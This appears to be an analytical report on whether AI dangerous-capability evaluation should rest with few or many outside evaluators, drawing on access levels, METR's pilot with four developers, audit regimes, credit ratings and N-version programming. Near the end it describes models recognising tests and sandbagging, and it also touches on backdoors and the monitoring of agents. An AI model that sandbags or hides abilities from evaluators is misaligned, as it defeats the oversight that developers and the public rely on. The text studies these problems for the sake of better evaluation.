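| AL3 | Full view of the internal computations, training towards any goal the evaluator chooses | Full internal reports and transcripts, detailed make-up of the training data | More than 20 business days | Probably the most accurate estimate, including signs that the model is hiding abilities |

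They consider AL1 suitable for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant capability jumps, and AL3 for still larger jumps where the decision to release depends on the result. They also match the three levels to three standards in the European Union's code of practice, though they concede that the code can be read differently. By this measure, the outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lasted less than a week, fell short of even AL1.

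Evaluators who can read a model's word probabilities can find dangerous answers that querying alone might miss. Suppose a model gives a dangerous short answer once in every thousand attempts. An attacker who can try ten thousand times would probably get it, but an evaluator who can only query the model 500 times has a 61% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who can read the probabilities may see at once that the answer has a 0.1% chance of appearing.

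One kind of access can't always make up for another. Backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, are very hard to find through queries alone, even for an evaluator who has seen the entire training set. Extra documents help little if a team has no time to read them. But access to a model's word probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline, because it reduces the number of attempts a team needs for a precise estimate.

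Deeper access also exposes more to theft. Someone who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design, and someone who can see all of its internals might recover some of its weights. As with hazardous test material, every additional organisation with such access adds to the risk of theft.

The exposure also depends on how long access lasts. Ten evaluators with 20 days of access each have 200 evaluator-days in total, the same as one evaluator with 200 days. What a thief could take depends on what each account can do. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person needs, logs of who did what, and rooms at the developer's offices for the most sensitive documents. Many of the deeper methods also work without the weights leaving the developer's servers.

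Having few evaluators creates a different risk of leaks, because an evaluator that works for several developers may pass what it learns about one developer to that developer's rivals, even unintentionally. If three evaluators serve the whole industry, each will know a good deal about every competitor. A developer worried about its trade secrets might prefer an evaluator that works for nobody else.

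In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. They think developers could offer AL2 now, since existing safeguards can probably handle the risk. The theft argument therefore supports limiting access to a few evaluators mainly for AL3. AL1 involves much less risk, so developers could offer it to many more teams.

### What four developers gave METR

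METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, shows how much access a single evaluator can get when developers trust it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. Because METR examined each company over a set period, rather than one model before its release, it can repeat the assessment on a schedule. It tentatively plans to do so in late 2026.

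METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, some of which required it to submit reports for approval. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

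Other terms favoured the companies. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could have withdrawn without public notice. Companies could redact or anonymise non-public details about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that needing good relations with the companies affected its choices. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions, but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

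In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR says the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. One of its researchers had also spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's agents. A developer seems unlikely to host twenty such researchers from twenty organisations at once.

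The pilot is good evidence that an evaluator needs developers' trust to test in depth, but weaker evidence that only one evaluator could earn that trust. METR and the companies had no template, but a second evaluator could start from their agreements. METR wants others to be able to repeat its process. It has also released Hawk, its software for running tests on a large scale, which at least one government unit already uses. A repeatable process and shared software both reduce a newcomer's fixed costs, though neither makes a developer trust the newcomer.

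### What nine other inspection regimes do

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked for lessons in other industries by comparing nine systems of inspection and audit, eight American and one European. They divided an audit into developing the rules and methods, collecting the evidence, and judging it. They then ranked the systems by how much of this work a public body did itself.

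To explain the differences, they scored each industry on seven factors and used a stand-in measure for each. Four of the factors make up what they call criticality:

- Risk uncertainty, from the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in development.
- Potential harm to outsiders, from the likelihood and impact of the most relevant event in the British government's risk register.
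- The cost of checking a company's claims, from how invasive the test procedure is.
- The sensitivity of the information, from the strictest official rules on who may see it.

The other three are market concentration, the rarity of the necessary skills (measured by salaries) and public attention (measured by news search results). Each factor scores 1 for low, 2 for medium or 3 for high. The table gives each industry's average score across all the factors.

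| What the auditors examine | Average score | Sensitivity of information | Rank for public involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | High | 1 |
| Aircraft safety | 2.43 | High | 2 |
| Medical software | 2.29 | Low | 3 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | Medium | 4 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | High | 5 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | High | 6 |
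| Radio and telecoms devices | 1.43 | High | 7 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Medium | 8 |
| Securities ratings | 1.50 | Medium | 9 |

Stein and colleagues take criticality to be the most prominent factor in how much of the work public bodies do, and they also associate market concentration with public involvement. They conclude that public bodies should take part directly in the most critical AI tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access, and that private auditors under public oversight could do much of the rest.

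The sensitivity column gives less support to the case for having few evaluators. Information about radio devices scores high because of export controls, yet private bodies do most of the auditing. Medical software scores low, yet the US Food and Drug Administration does most of the auditing itself. Nine cases are too few to separate the factors properly, but sensitivity alone clearly doesn't determine who does the audit.

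The comparison can't settle where AI belongs either, because AI's average score ranges from 1.7 to 2.86 depending on how dangerous and how concentrated the industry turns out to be. The lower figure is below the score for defence contractors, and the higher one is above the score for nuclear cybersecurity. Someone who already believes that AI is as dangerous as nuclear power will find support here for treating it the same way, but the comparison is not evidence for that belief.

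Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of staff for AI audits. One of their two methods takes the number of public auditors in other industries and scales it to the revenue of the American AI industry, which they put at $25 billion a year. This gives 600 to 900 people based on aviation, 100 to 200 based on medical devices, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity, though the nuclear figure is scaled up from a staff of about 40. Scaling by revenue also means that the estimate would rise with a developer's sales even if it released no new models.

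For their other estimate, they asked experts how many people each kind of test would need within one to three years if the risks prove high. Eleven experts from developers, regulators, universities and nonprofits replied. Running a model through an automated benchmark would take one to three people one week. An adversarial test, in which specialists try to draw out a dangerous capability, would take 10 to 100 people one month. High fixed costs are therefore a reason to have few adversarial testers, but hardly a reason to limit who runs benchmarks.

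These figures can also be used to estimate how many people it would take to repeat the work. Suppose developers release ten major models a year and each needs adversarial tests for three risks. If each test takes 10 to 100 people a month, one institute would need 25 to 250 people all year round. Three institutes that each ran all the tests would need 75 to 750. A government might have little difficulty paying for 75 people, but there may not be 750 who are qualified.

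Stein and colleagues did not measure how effective any of the nine regimes was, which they acknowledge and which is a larger limit of the comparison. They assume that a regime works well when its auditors suit the industry's conditions, and they don't claim to have shown cause and effect. For example, public bodies may inspect aircraft because that prevents crashes, or because politicians gave them the job decades ago and never reassigned it.

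Public involvement doesn't mean few evaluators either. A government can appoint outside specialists, and Stein and colleagues suggest that it choose auditors from a pool according to their expertise. Their evidence is about who should control the most critical tests, and it is little help in deciding how many organisations should carry them out.

### Does scarcity justify a permanent circle?

If qualified people are rare today, it makes sense to concentrate them where they can do the most good. Whether they should stay concentrated depends on whether the shortage lasts. *The Benchmark Ceiling* gives a reason to think the shortage will last, since deep expertise takes a long time to develop and few people combine it with the other skills needed. But the paper describes how expertise is distributed at any one time, and the number of experts can still grow. Thurnherr and colleagues expect that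 both public and private bodies can build expertise over time if they have the resources.

Other industries offer some support for this. In several of the regimes that Stein and colleagues examined, including aviation, public bodies learned through continued access to information, wrote more standardized guidelines, and over time left more of the auditing to private firms. That sequence would suit AI only if the tests become stable enough to standardize. So far each generation of models has needed new tests, and if that continues, there may never be a standard procedure to hand over.

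Limiting evaluation to a few bodies can also prolong the shortage of experts that justified the limit. People learn to draw out a model's abilities largely by doing it, so if only three organisations have access to unreleased models, new specialists have to come from those three or from the developers. Formal qualifications might help outsiders prove their skill, but *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* reports that no institution yet exists to certify AI evaluators. The paper proposes certifying people based on their performance in real evaluations, but outsiders would still need someone to let them take part.

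A shared secure facility could keep fixed costs from rising with the number of teams. One host would pay for the computers, the physical security and the standing agreements with developers. Evaluators from different organisations would take turns using the facility, with accounts that expire when they leave. With slots of 20 business days, a single workspace could serve about thirteen teams a year. In the earlier example, if the entire $6 million went on things the teams could share, four evaluators would cost $12 million in total, the same as one. But each team would still have to pay its own core staff, so the saving would be smaller.

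Rotation also has drawbacks. A team new to a model may spend its first week learning tools that a permanent team would already know. Developers would have to accept teams they hadn't dealt with before, and some, like OpenAI, insist on approving individual members. A host that controls admission could also become the bottleneck the facility was meant to remove.

Putting evaluators in one building wouldn't produce more virologists either. The six virologists in the earlier example could join a different team for each test instead of belonging permanently to one institute, much as specialist surgeons operate at several hospitals. Engineers from more organisations could then learn the work alongside them.

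## Would more evaluators bring better standards or easier passes?

Shared facilities might make more evaluators affordable, but rivalry between them would not necessarily improve the results. People who want few evaluators hope for consistency. If one body tests every model the same way, readers can compare this year's model with last year's, and one developer's with another's. People who want many evaluators hope that rivals will expose each other's weak methods and invent better ones. But evaluators could also compete for developers' invitations by being lenient.

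### Consistency without a single evaluator

Suppose one evaluator reports that a model succeeded in 30% of attacks like the one on the invented hospital, and six months later another evaluator reports 45% for the model's successor. The newer model may be better, or the second evaluator may have allowed it ten times as many tokens. A single evaluator avoids this problem only while it keeps its method the same, which is hard when each generation of models needs new tests. Even METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 roughly halved on review.

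Several evaluators can produce comparable figures if they test at least one model in common. In the example, the second evaluator could also run its test on the older model. If that model scores 40% with the second evaluator's method, only 5 of the 15 points are progress and the other 10 come from the change of evaluator. This works as long as the developer keeps the older model available and both evaluators publish their settings.

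Governments are trying to agree on methods of this kind. NAAIMES (2026), a network of nine countries and the European Union, has published a best-practice document for third-party evaluators. The network, which includes UK AISI and CAISSI's government, began in 2024 as a group of AI safety institutes and has since turned to the science of measurement. UK AISI reports that the Canadian institute argues evaluators should state an evaluation's purpose and method clearly, so that others can trust and compare the results, but keep hazardous details private.

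Standards can also cover the terms on which evaluators work. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside developers. Its conditions include that no developer owns or governs the evaluators, that they have no other significant business with the developer, and that their pay does not depend on their findings. Developers would also use several organisations and let them publish where their conclusions differ. Evaluators would disclose their methods and terms, be protected from retaliation, and get the same access as the developer's own senior risk assessors.

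The letter gives AEF-1, a standard that sets terms for outside evaluations, as one example of how to write down such conditions. It cites work by Transluce, SecureBio and METR, including METR's pilot with four developers, as early adoption of the standard. Common terms let any number of evaluators work under the same protections, and new evaluators know what to ask for. But common terms don't make evaluators' measurements comparable, since two evaluators could meet all of the letter's conditions and still use different token budgets.

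A common standard can also be too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too limited in scope to change what employers did. If every evaluator had to follow a similarly narrow standard for cyber tests, their results would be comparable but could all miss the same threat.

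### The arithmetic of evaluator shopping

Evaluator shopping can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest and competent. Suppose the true expected cost of a successful attack on the hospital is $2,000, below the $2,500 danger line. Each evaluator's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $500. The developer hires several evaluators and publishes only the highest estimate, which makes the model look safest.

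With two evaluators, the more favourable estimate differs from the average of the two by half the gap between them. The average is unbiased, and the expected gap is 2/√π, or about 1.13 standard deviations. A developer that reports the more favourable estimate therefore understates the risk by about 0.56 standard deviations on average. The table gives the figures for more evaluators.

| Evaluators hired | Expected understatement, in standard deviations | Average published cost | Chance that the most favourable estimate clears the model | Chance that the average of all estimates clears it |
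|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $2,000 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | $2,280 | 29% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.85 | $2,420 | 40% | 4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | $2,580 | 58% | 1% |

With five evaluators, a dangerous model will usually appear safe. This is the unilateralist's curse again, except that here the developer picks the most optimistic judgement. The developer doesn't need to pay for all five evaluations, because it can stop at the first one that clears the model.

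If the developer has to publish every result, the bias disappears and each additional evaluator makes the average more accurate. If the developer publishes only the most favourable result, readers can correct for the bias only if they know how many evaluators it hired. For the most favourable of three results, the correction is 0.85 standard deviations, and the corrected figure has a typical error of 0.75 standard deviations, compared with 0.58 for the average of all three. A public list of evaluations, with each one entered before anyone knows its result, would therefore help even if some results stayed private.

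Even with full publication, a developer can choose a lenient evaluator. Suppose one evaluator always allows 10 million tokens and another allows 100 million. A developer that wants a low score can hire the first and publish everything it finds. If the second evaluator then lowers its limit to win back work, standards will fall even though every result was published.

### What competition did to ratings and inspections

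Credit ratings are a well-known case of clients paying for their own evaluation. A company that sells bonds pays an agency to grade how likely the company is to repay them, and investors see the grade for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. Fitch's share of bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses these differences to study how the two older agencies responded between 1995 and 2006.

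Where Fitch gained more of the market, the older agencies' ratings became more generous and much worse at predicting default. An increase of one standard deviation in Fitch's share, about 14 percentage points, went with an average rise of 0.19 steps on the rating scale, equivalent to one company in five moving up a step. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time and controlled for its finances, the rise was equivalent to one company in nine moving up a step. In one version of the analysis, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

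Fitch's expansion was not an experiment, so something else could have made both Fitch and generous ratings more common in certain industries. Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch's growth didn't follow growth in borrowing or several measures of profitability. Accounting figures also predicted default at least as well where Fitch was strong, so default had not become harder to predict there.

Becker and Milbourn reject shopping as the explanation. Moody's and S&P rate essentially all publicly issued taxable corporate bonds in the United States, whether or not the company pays, so a company can't suppress a bad rating from either. They think it more likely that competition weakened the reward for a good reputation. An accurate rating takes effort now and brings in business later, so accuracy is worth less to an agency that expects to lose some of that business to a rival. Mistakes can also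 take years to discover, since a bond may default long after its first rating.

Competition doesn't always have this effect. Becker and Milbourn cite a study which found that insurance ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market that had only one rater. They also cite evidence that competition improves the work of equity analysts. Those analysts get their income indirectly from the investors who use their advice, and their short-term forecasts soon turn out right or wrong.

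Vehicle inspections provide more direct evidence of misconduct. New York State licenses private businesses to test car emissions and fixes the price, so they can't attract customers by charging less. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of about 0.07 percentage points in the pass rate. Only 7% of cars failed on average, so that rise is equivalent to passing about one in a hundred of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

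Several details suggest that the stations were passing cars to keep customers. Stations that tested only their owners' fleets, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when more rivals were nearby. New stations, which had few regular customers and often closed within a year, responded more strongly to rivals than established ones did. The law set a mandatory test procedure for all the cars, but competition still increased leniency, almost only for cars built before 2001, because the rules for newer cars made the test harder to manipulate.

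The effect is much larger in Chile, where the government uses public tenders to set how many firms may inspect cars in each local market. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) covers more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old. When a new competitor entered a market, the share of vehicles that passed the full inspection at existing stations rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions test alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations rejected about half as many polluting cars. Air pollution in those markets rose by about 20%. Pass rates began to rise at least two quarters before the competitor opened, which suggests that existing firms were already building a reputation for easy passes.

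Most of the damage came when a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. This would explain the small effect in New York, where stations already had plenty of rivals. Barahona and colleagues applied Bennett's method to Santiago, which has several competing firms, and also found almost no effect, although there is other evidence of cheating in Chile.

If AI evaluators competed for developers in this way, reducing their number from twenty to three might do little to make them stricter. To get the benefit that Barahona and colleagues found in monopolies, a government would have to leave only one evaluator or stop developers from choosing their own.

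### The number of evaluators or the client's choice

Barahona and colleagues recommend a single operator per market, but they also propose an alternative that keeps several. The government would assign each driver to a station, and drivers could switch only by trading for another assignment or paying a tax. In their model, trading works as well as a monopoly if it costs nothing to arrange, but the tax never works quite as well.

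An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a similar idea on industrial polluters. The state already certified environmental auditors, prescribed the report format, limited how many plants each team could audit, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Some audits cost less than the required measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

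Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose half the plants in each of two regions for a new system with four parts:

- The plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
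- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning the plant.
- From the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how accurate those repeat visits showed the readings to be.

In the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to do so. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Plants audited under the new system then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports.

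None of the four parts limited the number of auditors, so the experiment shows that false reports can fall sharply without consolidation. It doesn't show that random assignment would have worked without the other parts, such as the repeat visits. Duflo and colleagues introduced all four together and say they can't separate the effects experimentally, though they have other evidence that the accuracy payments had an effect of their own.

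Credit ratings show what can happen when a new competitor isn't paid by the companies it rates. Egan-Jones, a small agency, charges investors instead. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings before and after Egan-Jones began to cover the same companies. According to a summary by the CFA Institute (2014), S&P's ratings became three times as responsive to changes in credit risk, based on about 12,000 observations of 588 companies from 1999 to 2011. S&P seems to have reacted only where Egan-Jones had given a lower rating, so it wasn't simply copying its rival.

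S&P's ratings got worse after it faced competition from Fitch, but better after it faced competition from Egan-Jones. Xia attributes the improvement to S&P's greater concern for its reputation. Egan-Jones is paid by investors, so it has no reason to match S&P's leniency towards companies, and when it publishes a lower rating, investors may ask why S&P's is higher.

Egan-Jones was not necessarily the better agency. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. Investors can also want generous ratings. Some must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so they would like high ratings on bonds that pay high interest. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade such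 bonds. So a second evaluator that is funded differently can improve the first one's work even if it is also biased, provided that the two have different reasons to be wrong.

These studies suggest that the client's power affects standards more than the number of evaluators does. More competitors did harm when clients paid and could switch evaluators. They did no harm among the New York fleet stations, which had no outside customers, and Egan-Jones did some good. But the number still matters when clients pay and can switch, because in Chile one extra competitor gave drivers a choice they had not had before.

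### How far the lessons apply to AI

An AI developer's outside assessors tend to cover different fields, as they did for GPT-5, so the developer usually doesn't have several evaluations of the same risk from which to publish the most favorable. It can still choose beforehand who does each test.

Each specialist in such an arrangement has something like a local monopoly. A second evaluator in the same field would check the first but would also give the developer a choice, and the Chilean firms became lenient when there was such a choice. The effect depends on whether the developer picks one of the two or has to use both and let them publish. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks developers to use several evaluators and allow them to report their disagreements, which is much closer to using both.

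Outside evaluation of AI models is still largely voluntary, so even the only evaluator in a field competes with the option of having no outside test. A vehicle inspection station with a monopoly in Chile doesn't face this competition, because drivers there need a certificate from someone.

Payment matters less in AI than in the other industries, because METR and the government institutes don't depend on developers' fees. But an unpaid evaluator may still want to be invited back, since developers control access to their unreleased models. In one respect, AI evaluators are under more pressure than car inspectors, because there are so few developers. An inspection station that fails a car risks losing one driver out of hundreds, while an evaluator that angers one of the five major American developers could lose a fifth of its most important work.

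Becker and Milbourn's reason for dismissing ratings shopping doesn't apply to unreleased models. S&P can rate a company's bonds from public accounts even if the company objects, but nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's help. Complex financial products are a closer comparison because, as Becker and Milbourn note, their issuers can avoid a rating by withholding the information an agency needs. Models that anyone can download are more like ordinary corporate bonds, because evaluators such as METR can test them uninvited.

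In some ways, developers have better reasons to want the truth than drivers or polluting factories. A driver suffers little from his car's exhaust, whereas a developer could face lawsuits and regulation if its model contributed to a disaster. Similarly, in the Chilean study, competition raised pass rates for safety checks as well as emissions tests, but accidents did not increase, possibly because drivers still learned what was wrong with their cars and repaired them later. An AI evaluator might likewise give the developer a frank private report and publish a milder one. That would help the developer make the model safer, but it would mislead a government or customer who relied on the public version.

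New laws could bring AI closer to the old Gujarat system. The Illinois law already has developers hire their own auditors, though only to check compliance. If other laws require dangerous-capability evaluations and also have developers hire the evaluators, developers will need a favourable result and evaluators will have a new incentive to supply one. Lawmakers could remove much of that incentive, however many evaluators there are, by deciding who assigns and pays them.

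Gujarat's repeat checks would be harder to copy for AI, because there are so few models. An evaluator that tests three models a year, each with a 20% chance of a recheck, has about an even chance of having none that year. The recheckers would learn more by repeating a random fifth of the tasks in every evaluation. They would need the evaluator's settings and the same access to the model, but they could start from tasks that already work. The evaluator would not know in advance which tasks they would repeat.

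## Do a few evaluators make the same mistakes?

Repeating a fifth of an evaluator's tasks can expose a false or careless report, but not a fault in the tasks themselves, because both teams run the same ones. A second opinion protects against a mistake only if the second evaluator is unlikely to make it too. That depends on what the evaluators have in common, which you can't tell from the number of organisations.

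### What a second opinion is worth

An evaluator's error includes some that is its own and some that it shares with other evaluators, for instance because they all run the same faulty task. Averaging several evaluators' estimates reduces the individual errors, because some are too high and others too low, but it doesn't reduce the shared error. The correlation between two evaluators' errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If n evaluators are equally accurate and every pair has the same ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent evaluators.

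Five evaluators with a correlation of 0.6 are therefore equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent ones, while three with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 3/1.2 = 2.5. Adding more evaluators with a correlation of 0.6 hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent ones can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.7. In the hospital example, where one evaluator's estimate of the cost of an attack had a standard deviation of $500, averaging reduces this to $412 for the five evaluators and $316 for the three.

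The effect is larger when a danger goes unnoticed only if every evaluator misses it. If three evaluators each independently miss a dangerous capability 20% of the time, all three miss it in 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases. But if half of each evaluator's misses have a common cause, such as a token budget that is too small for the task, that cause alone makes all three miss it in 10% of cases. Their separate mistakes raise the total only to 10.1%. Adding more evaluators that share this problem can't bring the total below 10%.

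A reader who treats the three as independent will be far too reassured. Leaving false alarms aside, someone who initially thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe should put the probability of danger at 17% after one clean report. Three independent clean reports would lower it to under 1%, but three with the common cause would lower it only to 9%.

Independent errors also make false alarms more common when any one alarm counts. If each evaluator raises a false alarm on about 5% of safe models, three independent evaluators will raise at least one on about 14% of them. The table compares counting any one alarm with requiring two evaluators to agree, both when errors are independent and when half of them have a common cause.

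| Rule for three evaluators | Missed danger, independent | Missed danger, half in common | False alarm, independent | False alarm, half in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one alarm counts | 0.8% | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| At least two must agree | 10% | 13% | 0.7% | 3% |

Requiring evaluators to agree removes most false alarms but also loses most of the benefit of their independence. Whether to require agreement depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm blocks a release, false alarms are expensive. If it only leads other evaluators to rerun the successful attempt, a false alarm takes some staff time, and acting on a single evaluator's alarm seems better.

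### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers had a similar hope for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority's answer counts. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Engineers expected this approach to improve reliability because they assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

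Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students were not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 test cases, so that the tests would not filter the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

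Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The overlap did not come from students at one university learning the same habits, since two of the Californian programs failed on all 71 inputs that one Virginia program got wrong.

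About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Even the most experienced real-time programmer's program contained several faults that others in the group had also made.

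Extra versions still helped. According to figures in Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, an average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and an average group of three, voting by majority, failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the group would have failed on about one, so the usual calculation, which assumes independence, would have greatly overestimated the benefit of voting.

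Knight and Leveson wrote the reply nearly five years after their results first appeared, answering Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students. The critics objected that the programmers were students working without a strict development process, that the programs were tested too little, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. A UCLA experiment with six programs had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that what matters is whether programs fail on the same input, which UCLA had not reported, and that their own programs failed far less often than those in the earlier UCLA work. They also pointed to a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, whose team included one of the critics. *An experimental evaluation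 of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reported that those programs did not fail independently either.

The reply is convincing on the narrow point that separately written programs don't necessarily fail independently. It doesn't show how much their failures will overlap in other cases, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied. All of these experiments used small programs.

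*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined the faults behind the programs' joint failures. Many of these failures came from faults in unrelated parts of the programs, and they coincided because certain inputs were hard for everyone. Likewise, two evaluators could write different cyber tasks and both underestimate a model that needs a bigger token budget than either can afford.

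UCLA's specification was 64 pages long and prescribed much of the design, while Knight and Leveson's was six pages long and let programmers choose their method. Avizienis himself accepted that telling programmers how to solve a problem reduces diversity. A standard for AI evaluation that fixes the tasks, the harness and the scoring will probably reduce diversity too, though one that only lists what evaluators must report would not necessarily do so.

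Nobody appears to have measured ρ for dangerous-capability evaluators, and doing so would be hard. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that almost never fails. Evaluators pose a related problem, because we learn that they missed a capability only if someone later finds it. The best available approach is to look for what evaluators have in common.

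### Where AI evaluators overlap

The most visible overlap between evaluators is in their test sets, such as Cybench and Intercode in the three governments' joint exercise. A single evaluator may also use one test set for several purposes. METR uses its HCAST tasks, which are mostly software work, to help measure how capable models are. It has also used them as the ordinary work in experiments on whether one model can notice another doing something it shouldn't. A flaw in the tasks could therefore distort METR's estimates of both what agents can do and how well other models can monitor them.

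Evaluators also share software. METR built its own system for running tests, Vivaria, in 2023, but has since moved to Inspect, which UK AISI developed and many others use. Before relying on Inspect, METR (2026) ran five models on the same tasks in both systems. Two models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in Vivaria, for reasons METR couldn't identify. The differences were modest and well within the uncertainty of the estimates, and they almost vanished on a newer set of tasks. METR could make this comparison only because it had two systems. If every evaluator uses Inspect, a setting that holds some models back will lower those models' scores everywhere, and there will be no results from another system to compare them with. Likewise, a fault in a testing environment that several developers share, such as Irregular's, can affect all their results.

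Language models may become another component that evaluators share. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with N-version programming again because language models have made extra versions of a program so cheap to write. But versions written by one model may well contain the same misunderstandings, and so may tests written by that model. METR already uses language models, along with keyword searches and human reviewers, to find runs in which a model cheated. Ten evaluators who relied on the same model to read their logs would tend to overlook the same tricks.

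The choice of method can matter more than any of this. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. In CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. The Naptime project then gave the same model a different harness, and it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. If ten organisations had run the original version, they would all have reported about 5%, and their agreement would have seemed to confirm a figure that one team with a different approach showed to be wrong.

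Evaluators also need to think of a threat before they can test for it. Barnett and Thiergart expect limited threat modelling to miss some risks, partly because models learn from very different material than people do. They suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might spot biological threats that no human has considered. Evaluators drawn from the same small pool of experts are likely to miss similar threats. Funding can further narrow the range of threats tested. If one foundation paid for most of the independent biology tests, it would largely decide which tests existed, based on which threats it thought mattered.

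One cause of shared mistakes is the model itself. If a model can recognise a test and sandbag (deliberately underperform), it may mislead every evaluator that relies on behavioural tests, even if their tasks differ. METR (2026) observed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment to a substantial degree. If such a model did sandbag, another behavioural test would add little protection. Other kinds of evidence would help more, such as records of how the model behaves in the developer's everyday work or an examination of its internal computations.

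### One measure with many users

METR's time horizon shows how much influence a single evaluator's choices can have. It is the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time, where length is how long a human expert needs. METR runs each model on about 230 tasks, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Other organisations build on METR's results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR's analysis. Forecasters extrapolate the series, and one outside reanalysis uses METR's data to estimate when models will reach a horizon of 125 years, which it connects with the AI Futures group's forecast of automated coding. Several charts and forecasts can therefore seem to support each other even though they all depend on the same tasks.

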